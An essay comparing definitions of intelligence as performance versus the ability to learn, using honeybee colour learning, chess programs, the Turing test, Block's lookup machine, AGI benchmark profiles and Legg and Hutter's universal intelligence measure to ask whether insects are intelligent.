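# Intelligence as the ability to learn, and whether insects are intelligent

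## The question and the argument

Intelligence usually refers to a group of mental abilities that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers all use the word but have no agreed definition. *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), an account of a meeting of neuroscientists who work on animals from flies to macaques, reprints a selection of the 71 or more definitions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compiled. Some of these define intelligence by how well a system does at its tasks. Others mention the ability to learn, usually as one item among several.

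The difference between skill and learning seldom matters in people, because a person who does something well has nearly always learned to do it. It matters a good deal for insects and machines, which can have one without the other. A chess program and a honeybee are useful examples to compare.

Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. It looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a neural network, a large set of numerical settings. Before releasing the program, the developers adjusted these settings using more than 100 billion example positions for version 18 and hundreds of billions for version 19. While searching for a move, Stockfish corrects its scores using patterns found in that same search, but the network stays the same no matter how many games the program plays.

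Honeybees can learn from experience. In his Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (1973), the zoologist Karl von Frisch recalled placing a coloured paper among grey ones on an outdoor table and setting a dish of sugar syrup on the coloured one. Bees from a nearby hive learned to pick out the colour from the greys. He published the result in 1914, according to *Seeing in colour* (Dyer, Garcia and colleagues, 2015). He trained the bees only to find out whether they see colour at all, which many biologists then doubted.

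Later work showed how quickly bees can learn a colour. Randolf Menzel trained bees one at a time with pure coloured lights. After a single sugar reward on blue-violet, they responded strongly to that colour in tests without sugar, and the memory could last six days (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014, *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*). Other colours took a few rewards. Not every bee learns this quickly. *The impact of landscape complexity and composition on honey bee visual learning* reports a test of 934 honeybees in which, on the first trial, just over 400 chose the yellow strip that carried sugar. On the fifth trial, just over 600 did.

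If we define intelligence by performance, the program is intelligent, at least at chess, and the bee is not, but the reverse is true if we define intelligence as the ability to learn.

A similar dispute arose in the 1990s over Deep Blue, the computer that in 1997 became the first to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match under standard tournament conditions. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, attributes the victory to brute computing force, and IBM's website at the time denied that the machine used artificial intelligence. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, the computer scientist Korf (1997) replied that it did. He thought IBM had equated AI with imitating human thinking, and he agreed that Deep Blue did not meet that standard, since it examined about 200 million positions a second. But its method of looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions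 was one of the oldest in AI, and Korf saw no reason not to call it AI. The two sides agreed on how the machine worked and disagreed on what counts as AI.

Another computer scientist, Robert Levinson, thought Deep Blue lacked adaptability. In UCSC's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*, a university news story from just before the 1997 match, he granted Deep Blue a place somewhere on the scale of intelligence but called it a long way from the real thing. His group had built a program called Morph, which started with the legal moves and an opponent, was told only whether it had won or lost, and worked out which board patterns were worth remembering. Early versions occasionally beat novice tournament players but then stopped improving. Deep Blue played far better chess than Morph, but Morph ranks higher if intelligence is judged by the ability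 to learn.

### Definition, criterion and measure

The question is hard partly because people asked to define intelligence give three different kinds of answer. A definition states what intelligence is, a criterion is a sign people use to recognise it, and a measure gives its amount.

Chemists distinguish between definitions, criteria and measures of acidity. By one standard definition, an acid is a substance that gives up protons. Turning blue litmus paper red is a criterion, and pH is a measure of how acidic a solution is. A substance can meet the definition but fail the criterion. Ethanol, for example, gives up a proton to a strong enough base but does not turn litmus red.

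Writers on intelligence are less careful to distinguish a definition from a measure. Legg and Hutter's summary, which Gogola and colleagues adopt as a working definition, begins "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals". The sentence is phrased as a definition but uses the verb "measures".

The ability to learn can be treated as a definition of intelligence, a sign of it, or a measure of it. On the first view, intelligence simply is the ability to learn. On the second, intelligence is something else, such as the flexible pursuit of goals, and learning is evidence of it. The philosopher Ellen Fridland treats learning as a criterion of intelligence in roughly this way. On the third, the speed of learning measures how much intelligence there is. The Victorian naturalist George Romanes and the AI researcher François Chollet both tie intelligence to learning, but Romanes was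 looking for a sign of mind and Chollet for a measure of intelligence.

How learning relates to intelligence determines what we can conclude from the bee at the blue card. If intelligence is the ability to learn, the bee is intelligent, which settles the question. If learning is a sign of intelligence, we can ask whether the sign is ever misleading. If learning is the measure of intelligence, the bee falls somewhere on a scale, perhaps very low, and the question is how intelligent it is.

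### Learning, performance, priors and instinct

Learning is a lasting change in behaviour, or in the capacity for it, that comes from the individual's own experience rather than from growth, fatigue, injury or arousal. A bee has learned if it heads for blue because blue held syrup yesterday, but not if it stops feeding because it is full. A bee that has learned the colour but is kept in the hive by rain still counts, because its capacity for the behaviour has changed. Evolution does not count, because over thousands of generations a species can come to prefer blue without any individual bee learning anything. Types of learning range from getting used to a harmless noise to picking up a rule.

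Performance, or skill, is how well a system does a task now, regardless of how it gained the ability. A grandmaster who has studied for thirty years and a newly downloaded chess program may both beat the same opponent.

Priors are what a system knows or can do before it has any experience of the task. An animal gets its priors from evolution. Honeybees new to foraging already prefer targets that reflect violet light of around 410 nanometres, though Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues add that training quickly overrides the preference. A machine gets its priors from the people who build it. The chess computer Deep Blue began each match with a stored table of opening moves and a way of scoring positions that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped improve.

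Stockfish is a harder case because its network was trained on billions of positions, which one could fairly call learning. But the finished program cannot learn anything more.

An instinct is a complex behaviour that appears without being learned. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher of science Halina lists nest building by birds, web construction by spiders and mound building by termites as the usual examples. An instinct is therefore one kind of prior, which appears as a whole pattern of action. Instincts can produce excellent results, such as a well-engineered spider's web, so impressive behaviour in an insect is not by itself evidence that it learns.

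### The size of the brains

A honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons in a brain of about one cubic millimetre, and some 430,000 of them are in the parts of the brain that handle vision (*Arthropod spatial cognition*). A million is a fair round number for bees, but the count varies with sex and species. Honeybee drones have about 1,150,000 neurons. *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (Barrett and Godfrey, 2026) reports an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females of a solitary desert bee and 0.89 million in males. These counts include other cells as well as neurons.

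Fruit flies have between a sixth and a quarter as many neurons as worker bees, depending on the count. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted cells from whole brains and found an average of about 199,000 neurons per fly. A complete wiring diagram, which researchers traced from electron microscope images of one female's brain, contains 139,255, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The fly's neurons are still densely connected. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports around 100 million synapses, the junctions at which neurons pass signals. The insects with the fewest neurons are wasps smaller than some single-celled organisms. Adults of one such species have only 215 brain neurons that still have a nucleus, yet tiny insects of this kind fly, mate and search for hosts.

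The usual figure for a person is 86 billion neurons, roughly a hundred thousand for every neuron in a bee. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces this figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that such a small sample narrows the average only to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting technique on five women's brains and found an average of about 67 billion. The reason for the gap is unclear, but an error of twenty billion either way hardly matters for a comparison with insects.

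### The argument, step by step

1. Whatever can learn is intelligent.
2. Insects can learn.
3. So insects are intelligent.
4. Some very simple machines can learn too.
5. So those machines are intelligent, or step 1 is wrong.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so anyone who denies that insects are intelligent must reject step 1 or step 2. The argument has no premise about brain size. An insect's small brain may make the conclusion surprising, but anyone who thinks a million neurons are too few for intelligence needs a different account of intelligence from the one in step 1.

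Step 1 is half of a stronger rule, the learning criterion, under which a system is intelligent if and only if it can learn. Step 1 is enough to count the bee as intelligent. To exclude Stockfish, one also needs the other half, that nothing is intelligent unless it can learn. One can accept either half and reject the other.

A clear case of learning without intelligence would refute step 1, and many writers think such cases are common. On what Halina calls the Standard View, neither instinct nor association is intelligent. Association is learning that one event goes with another or that an action brings a result. The view is that an animal limited to these has to try things until something works, whereas an intelligent animal can work out beforehand what is likely to succeed.

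Halina's best example is the chickens that played noughts and crosses against customers in American arcades from the 1970s and seldom lost. Trainers had taught each bird to peck a switch when a light flashed, but a computer program chose the moves, so the chickens' learning did not explain their wins. Anyone who accepts step 1 still has to call the birds intelligent because they learned to peck. That conclusion is not absurd, but it shows how little an animal has to do to count as intelligent under step 1.

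Halina rejects the Standard View because inborn tendencies and association support flexible behaviour in ways too complex to divide simply into intelligent and mechanical. This does not help defend step 1, because Halina also regards "intelligence" as an umbrella term, useful for referring to a broad class of phenomena but too general for detailed work. On that view, it is better to ask which particular things a bee can do.

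To reject step 2, one would have to show that the apparent learning is something else. A bee that flies to blue, for example, may have liked blue all along. This explanation fails for the test of 934 honeybees, because the bees showed no significant preference for either colour on the first trial. It is less certain that step 2 holds for all insects, since researchers have trained very few of the roughly one million named species. In *Associative Learning in Insects*, Hollis and Guillette describe an old view that learning evolves in some species and not in others, depending on how predictable their surroundings are. They also describe a growing consensus, especially among neuroscientists, that any animal with a nervous system should be able to learn. If the old view is right, steps 2 and 3 may hold only for some insects. Many non-scientists regard ants as reflex automata, as Dornhaus and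 Franks note in *Individual and collective cognition in ants and other insects* (2008), although experiments have repeatedly found flexible and learned behaviour in them.

The machines of step 4 can be very simple. One consists of matchboxes and coloured beads and gets better at noughts and crosses with practice. An objector could try to show that the change in such a device does not last, or that it comes from the person operating it and not from the machine's own experience. The objector could also define learning more narrowly, for instance by requiring that the learner have goals of its own. But the narrower definition would apply to step 2 as well, so the objector would need some evidence that bees meet it. Requiring a nervous system would include bees and exclude the matchboxes, but the objector would have to explain why the material matters when the change in behaviour is the same.

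That leaves the choice in step 5. One can accept that the machines are intelligent, which is easiest if they are so only to a tiny degree. One can also strengthen step 1, so that a system must learn many different things or apply what it has learned to new situations, or drop step 1. Dropping it would not show that insects lack intelligence, because it removes only one reason for thinking they have it, and a bee might still qualify on other evidence.

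## Defining intelligence by human-level performance

Calling Stockfish intelligent at chess means comparing it with people, since the evidence is that it beats them. Many writers on machine intelligence apply the same comparison more widely, calling a system intelligent if it performs as well as a person, regardless of how it acquired the ability.

### From the imitation game to general intelligence

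The best-known version of this definition comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked whether machines can think. He thought that answering by how people normally use the words would turn the question into an opinion poll, so he proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. The machine succeeds if, over many rounds, judges do no better than chance. Turing predicted only that, within about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Writers still disagree on whether today's chatbots have passed the test.

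The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Turing treated passing his test as enough for intelligence but not necessary for it, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to do what would take intelligence in a person. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the definition as typical of its time. Researchers then dismissed learning as memorising, so AI textbooks often left it out until the mid-1980s. The chess computer Deep Blue clearly counts as AI under Minsky's definition, which covers only the tasks a machine does and leaves open whether the machine itself is intelligent.

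A program that only plays chess could meet Minsky's definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system that would match people in all areas. OpenAI's founding charter defines it as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it is unclear which tasks count and how many make up "most". Surveys of experts often use a similar standard, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

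Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that money is a poor sign of intelligence, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. By their definition, a system has AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from over a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from it, gave each ten percentage points, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. A system that scores 100 per cent has AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models, from 2023 and 2025:

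| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the totals are out of date. The zeros for long-term memory storage matter more here, because Hendrycks and colleagues define this as the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-5 could take in new facts during a conversation but did not keep them afterwards. One test is whether a system can link two unrelated things and later recall the second when given the first. Von Frisch's bees did roughly this with a colour and syrup, though a bee would fail almost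 everything else on the list.

Lasting learning accounts for only a tenth of the score, so a system that never learned anything permanently could still reach 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this inability to amnesia and advise testers to report the ten component scores as well as the total.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Testers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into a total. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues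 published no scores for real systems, and they think existing tests cover learning, attention and social cognition poorly.

### The case for a human standard

Most people have a fair idea of what an educated adult can do, and psychologists have long experience of testing it. For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, gives high marks to those based on such tests. Human performance is also what people care about in practice. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can do a job may not mind how the machine gained the skill.

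Judging intelligence by performance also guards against prejudice. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block, who rejects this standard, gives an example in its favour. Suppose we met Martians, traded with them, read their scientific papers and enjoyed their films, and then found that their minds worked by quite different mechanisms from ours. Block agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent.

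Shieber explains the attraction of Turing's test by comparing intelligence to fluency in a language. Someone who has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian cannot be faking fluency, because talking like that is what fluency is. People who accept the test think of intelligence in the same way, while those who reject it think of intelligence more like a cold, whose symptoms someone can fake without being ill.

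### Whether skill can be bought

Chollet accepts that skill at chess is good evidence of learning in a person, but argues that the same inference fails for machines, because builders can give a machine skill by programming in their own knowledge or by providing huge amounts of training data.

Deep Blue got its skill mostly from what its engineers built into it. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need general abilities such as planning and learning to play top-level chess, because people need them. Deep Blue won without them, and researchers learned how to build a chess machine but little about human thought. Chollet compares programs of this kind to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof, because the intelligence belongs to the engineers.

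Large amounts of data can also produce skill at one task without ability at others. Chollet's simplest case is a program that stores a vast number of past situations, each with a good response, and meets a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

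Chollet uses the same argument to explain an old complaint among AI researchers. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking. Chollet sides with the critics, even though they seem to be changing the standard, because playing checkers well had been evidence of intelligence only in people.

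He concedes that skill is the right thing to measure if the skill is all we want. Defenders of the standard can also point out that giving a system one skill is much easier than giving it all of them. In Turing's test the judge may raise any subject, and Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their tasks private so that developers cannot train for them.

A recent result in mathematics supports this second reply. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, as an example of how far AI models have come. No developer could have supplied the proof in advance, because nobody had one. However, the proof does not show how much training it took, which matters more to Chollet than the result.

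### Block's lookup machine

Block's argument against Turing's test does not depend on how any real program works. He imagines one, and reasons as follows:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A large team with enough time could therefore list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
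3. A very simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and prints the next line, and it does the same for each later sentence.
4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, so it would pass the test.
5. All it does is look things up, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".

So being able to hold a sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all. If the machine makes a good pun, the credit belongs to whichever programmer thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own intelligence.

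The obvious trouble is the size of the list. Block himself gives a rough figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover:

t = log₂(αr³) / β

Here t is the length of the conversation in seconds, and r is the radius of the store in light-seconds. A light-second is the distance light travels in a second. α is the number of bits that fit into a sphere one light-second in radius, and β is the number of bits of information in a second of talk. Shieber set α at about 4.8 × 10¹³¹, a gross overestimate that allows one bit for every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than any particle. He put β at about 17, based on normal speaking speed.

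A bigger store hardly helps, because the length of conversation it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. Each extra second of talk makes the table about 100,000 times larger, and a store the size of the universe would last for 37 seconds. Light could not cross such a store before the test ended, and the largest store whose answers could arrive in time would last for about 27 seconds, compared with the five minutes Turing had in mind.

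Block had anticipated this objection and answered that his machine need only be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation, then nothing unintelligent could have that capacity, even in an imaginary universe with more room. Shieber grants the point but denies that it damages the test. Since no such table fits into our universe, a machine that passes a real test must be doing something other than looking up answers. Both can be right. Block's machine is a counterexample to sensible conversation as a definition of intelligence, but sensible conversation could still serve as a criterion for intelligence, as litmus does for acids. Shieber claims to have shown only that Block's machine is no argument against this criterion, not that the criterion is sound.

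One could also amend the definition to require that a system converse sensibly without a table or search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that anyone who does this accepts his point that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts step 5 instead. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table by computing its response to every possible input in advance. The table would be an optimised version of the same program, and anyone who considered the program intelligent would have no obvious reason to deny that the table is too. A defender of Block could answer that the thinking happened while the procedure ran, and that the table only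 stores the results.

Block suggests that his machine lacks a certain richness of information processing, which may have to do with general principles of problem solving and learning, though he does not say exactly what is missing. If people ever build an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by giving it ways to learn.

### Infants, bees and stones

A baby cannot hold a conversation, do a job or take a test for educated adults, and neither can a bee or a stone. On Burnell and colleagues' scale, a bee and a stone would get the same score for reasoning, because neither would outperform any human. If intelligence is human-level performance, none of the three is intelligent, even though the baby will be talking within a few years and the bee can learn a colour in a few visits to a food source.

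Turing would not have drawn this conclusion, because he did not think failing his test proved anything. But this means the test cannot be used to compare a bee with a stone, since both would fail it. A defender could also say that writers on AGI want to know when machines will match people and never meant to rank animals. That is fair, but their definitions then describe human-level intelligence rather than intelligence in general.

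Minsky's definition has the opposite problem. A person would need intelligence to head straight home without a map after wandering several kilometres by a winding route, and foraging bees do this routinely. A spider that builds its web by instinct and a pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers also perform tasks that would take intelligence in a person.

Another option is to lower the standard from what an educated adult can do to something a bee can do, such as telling blue from grey. The bee would then rank above the stone, but so would a camera, and the standard would no longer be human performance.

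### Uneven performance

Human level is hard to define even for machines that do compete with people, because their strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. They used only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong.

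The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in sets of four closely related versions, and Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this stricter measure. Across all the models, 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects.

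Individual people answered the original question from each set correctly only 91 per cent of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved. The larger difference between people and models was in the kinds of question they did well on. On a wider pool of questions, people did best at vision and worst at mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse order.

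The gap between people and AI models depends heavily on the test. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96 per cent on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while the best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved 11 per cent. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.5, beat people in every category of spatial question about real images, but that people outperformed all the standard models on simulated scenes.

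A yes-or-no standard is awkward for systems with uneven abilities. If a system must match people at everything, a model that can prove a famous conjecture fails because it miscounts mugs. If a high average is enough, a system with no lasting memory can pass. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. instead report a profile of separate abilities, which describes the system better but does not settle how weak it can be at one ability and still count as human-level.

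Defining intelligence by human-level performance also requires choosing which people to compare against. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the objection that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues deal with this by specifying their sample, which makes the comparison definite, but a sample with less schooling would set a lower standard.

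### Chollet's human frame of reference

Chollet rejects skill as the measure of intelligence, but he thinks the comparison with people is necessary. In his view human intelligence is broad but far from universal, and he compares it to physical fitness. A very fit person can climb mountains, swim across lakes and play basketball, but could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but poor at finding the longest one, and they can hardly deal with four-dimensional puzzles. Any intelligence applies to some range of tasks, and Chollet thinks human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. He therefore opposes Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every system on one absolute scale.

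*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also starts from the premise that human cognition is not general, but concludes instead that the human standard is needlessly narrow and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Chollet also wants to measure adaptation, but on tasks that people can do. He would start a person and a machine with similar priors, give them tasks that neither had met, and compare how efficiently they gained skill. He admits that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence unlike their own, and gives octopus camouflage as an example. Under his approach, a bee would get credit only for tasks that people can also do, such as learning which colour goes with food.

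## Defining intelligence by the ability to learn

### Romanes's test of mind

The idea of judging a creature by whether it can gain skill is older than AI. In the 1880s the naturalist George Romanes used it to decide which animals have minds, in a passage of his book *Animal Intelligence* extracted as *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*. According to *Mind*, Forsdyke's web page about his work, Romanes was a research associate of Charles Darwin and hoped to show that the minds of animals and people form a continuous series. To do that, he needed a test he could apply to animals very unlike himself.

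Romanes started with things that nobody thinks have minds. Rivers and wind move, but they aren't alive, and they always do the same thing in the same circumstances. A living thing that seems to choose is a better candidate for having a mind, but appearances can mislead. If a man's broken back cuts the nerves between his brain and his legs, his feet still jerk away when someone tickles them, though he is unaware of it. His spinal cord produces the movement without his brain. Romanes called this reflex action and compared it to a machine that moves when an operator touches the right spring.

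His test was the question "Does the organism learn to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones", as a result of its own experience? He reasoned as follows:

1. A reflex depends on an inherited mechanism that produces a fixed response to a given stimulus.
2. Heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes to that mechanism during one animal's lifetime.
3. So an animal that changes its behaviour because of what has happened to it is doing more than a reflex.

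Romanes went further than the three steps and took this as evidence of mind. No inherited mechanism could specify which colour of paper would hold von Frisch's syrup, but bees do inherit a nervous system that links colours with food after a few rewards. That system may be as mechanical as a reflex. Romanes saw this difficulty but put it aside, saying only that reflexes are predictable and mental adjustments are not.

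He also applied the test only to living organisms, because he considered everything else too unlike himself. Someone who follows him can therefore accept learning as a sign of mind in a bee but not in a machine. That refusal is based on how much a machine differs from a person, not on how well it learns.

### Is the test too hard or too easy?

The physiologist Jacques Loeb used a narrower form of the test. According to *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (Yerkes, 1905), he held that the ability to profit by experience is the sign of associative memory, and that associative memory is the sign of consciousness. In associative memory, one event brings to mind another that once occurred with it. *The Intelligence of Invertebrate Animals* (Shipley, 1924), a popular booklet, gives the example of a newly hatched chick, which pecks at anything of about the right size but leaves the next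 caterpillar alone after tasting a foul one.

Loeb accepted that such a memory existed in most mammals and in birds, but he found it in only some frogs and fish and thought the question difficult for invertebrates. Shipley quotes him dismissing reports of it in worms, starfish and jellyfish as "plain romance" or as temporary effects mistaken for memory. For instance, a stimulus can make an animal's tissues more acidic, and the animal then reacts differently until the acid clears.

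The physiologist Albrecht Bethe relied on the same sign and drew bolder conclusions. He gave a crab five or more encounters with a dangerous object, found no evidence that the crab had learned to avoid it, and decided that crabs have no mental life. He concluded the same about ants and bees, which he regarded as reflex machines. Yerkes replied that later experiments had already proved Bethe wrong, and that nobody can say how many chances an animal should get, since a crayfish might need a hundred experiences to learn what a dog learns in five. Bees were a particularly bad example for Bethe, because Menzel's bees learned blue-violet from a single reward.

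Yerkes also worried that the test is too easy to pass, because he believed that experience can modify all living matter. The zoologist Herbert Jennings had seen the behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, change for a short time after repeated stimulation. Yerkes argued that the ability to learn is worthless on its own as a sign of consciousness, unless one is ready to say that everything alive is conscious.

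He proposed six signs instead, roughly in order of increasing importance. Three concern the body: its general form, its nervous system, and how specialised the parts of that system are. The other three concern behaviour: telling one stimulus from another, changing with experience, and producing new behaviour without apparent prompting. He matched the three behavioural signs to three grades of consciousness, which he called discriminative, intelligent and rational. An animal reaches the intelligent grade by learning from experience. A sea anemone reacts differently to different stimuli, but nobody had yet shown that it learns, so Yerkes provisionally placed it in the lowest grade.

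Yerkes thought that how an animal learns mattered far more than whether it does. If he had to choose a single sign, he would choose the speed of learning. Although his standard was stricter than Romanes's, he judged insects no less generously, and he ended by suggesting that an ant might have a consciousness as complex as a person's.

### From a sign of mind to a definition of intelligence

Romanes, Loeb and Yerkes treated learning as evidence of mind or consciousness. In his booklet, Shipley instead defines intelligence as the power to form memory associations and to learn by experience. By that definition, earthworms are intelligent. He describes an experiment in Prague in which some 500 worms crawled one at a time down a T-shaped passage. Those that turned left got a mild electric shock. After about 200 trips nearly all of them turned right, and when the experimenter moved the shock to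 the right-hand side, they switched to turning left after only 65. Shipley adds that failing to train an animal proves nothing, because the method may have been wrong.

Psychologists who worked with people were using similar definitions, several of which Legg and Hutter (2007) quote in *Universal Intelligence*. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". S. S. Colvin considered people intelligent to the extent that they had learned, or could learn, to adjust to their environment. H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

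These definitions give different results in unusual cases. If an illness left a well-educated woman unable to form new memories, she would still be intelligent under Colvin's definition, because she has learned to adjust to her environment. Under Dearborn's, she would be unintelligent, or much less intelligent, because she has lost the capacity to learn. Most people would agree with Colvin about her. But if his definition applied to machines, the words "has learned" would also make Stockfish intelligent, because of its past training.

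Legg and Hutter compare a child with an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that the adult knows how to avoid. They think the disagreement about which is more intelligent is about time. Experience alone may be enough to solve a problem at once, and a system that tries enough solutions will eventually find one that works. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. This makes it a matter of degree, so it can be measured.

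Ordinary IQ tests hardly measure the ability to learn directly. They are mostly static tests, which measure what someone can do on the day, so a person with little schooling may do badly despite a great capacity to learn. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each one, which the person has to use on the next. Dynamic tests are expensive and leave more room for the examiner's bias, but Legg and Hutter point out that one can automate the examiner when testing machines. Experiments on animals already work much like dynamic tests, with sugar or a shock as the feedback.

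### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure very different systems on one scale, including "humans, dogs, flies, robots" and various computer programs. Since nobody can explain a task to a fly, they borrowed animal trainers' method of using reward to show a system how well it is doing.

They imagine an agent, meaning anything that acts, exchanging signals with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses whether a toss of two coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are weighted, a player who keeps count will eventually notice, change the guess and earn more than a player who does not.

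The formula adds up an agent's success over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from the first step on. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
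- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
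- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep to the limit on reward.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth.

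To illustrate their measure, Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner, which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has worked best after its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but chess is only one environment, and a complicated one, so it has a tiny weight. In the many simple environments where the same action always brings reward, the basic learner soon finds that action and Deep Blue does not, so the learner scores higher.

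As an invented example, suppose there were only three environments, two simple ones with a complexity of 3 bits each and chess with a complexity of 20 bits. The learner gets 0.8 in each simple environment and 0 at chess, so its score is 2 × ⅛ × 0.8 = 0.2. Deep Blue gets 0.1 in each simple environment and the maximum of 1 at chess, so its score is 0.025 plus about a millionth.

Slightly more complex agents rank higher still. In one environment, modeled on a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward at each step or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down on the next step and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that step. The basic learner considers only the next reward, so it mostly stays at the bottom, while an agent that estimates the next two rewards climbs.

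This measures performance, but it ranks agents by how well they learn, because an agent does not know at the start which environment it is in, and a slow learner misses rewards while finding out. A bee that comes to prefer whatever colour has been rewarded is doing roughly what the basic learner does. Nobody has calculated a bee's score, but by the same reasoning it would be higher than Deep Blue's.

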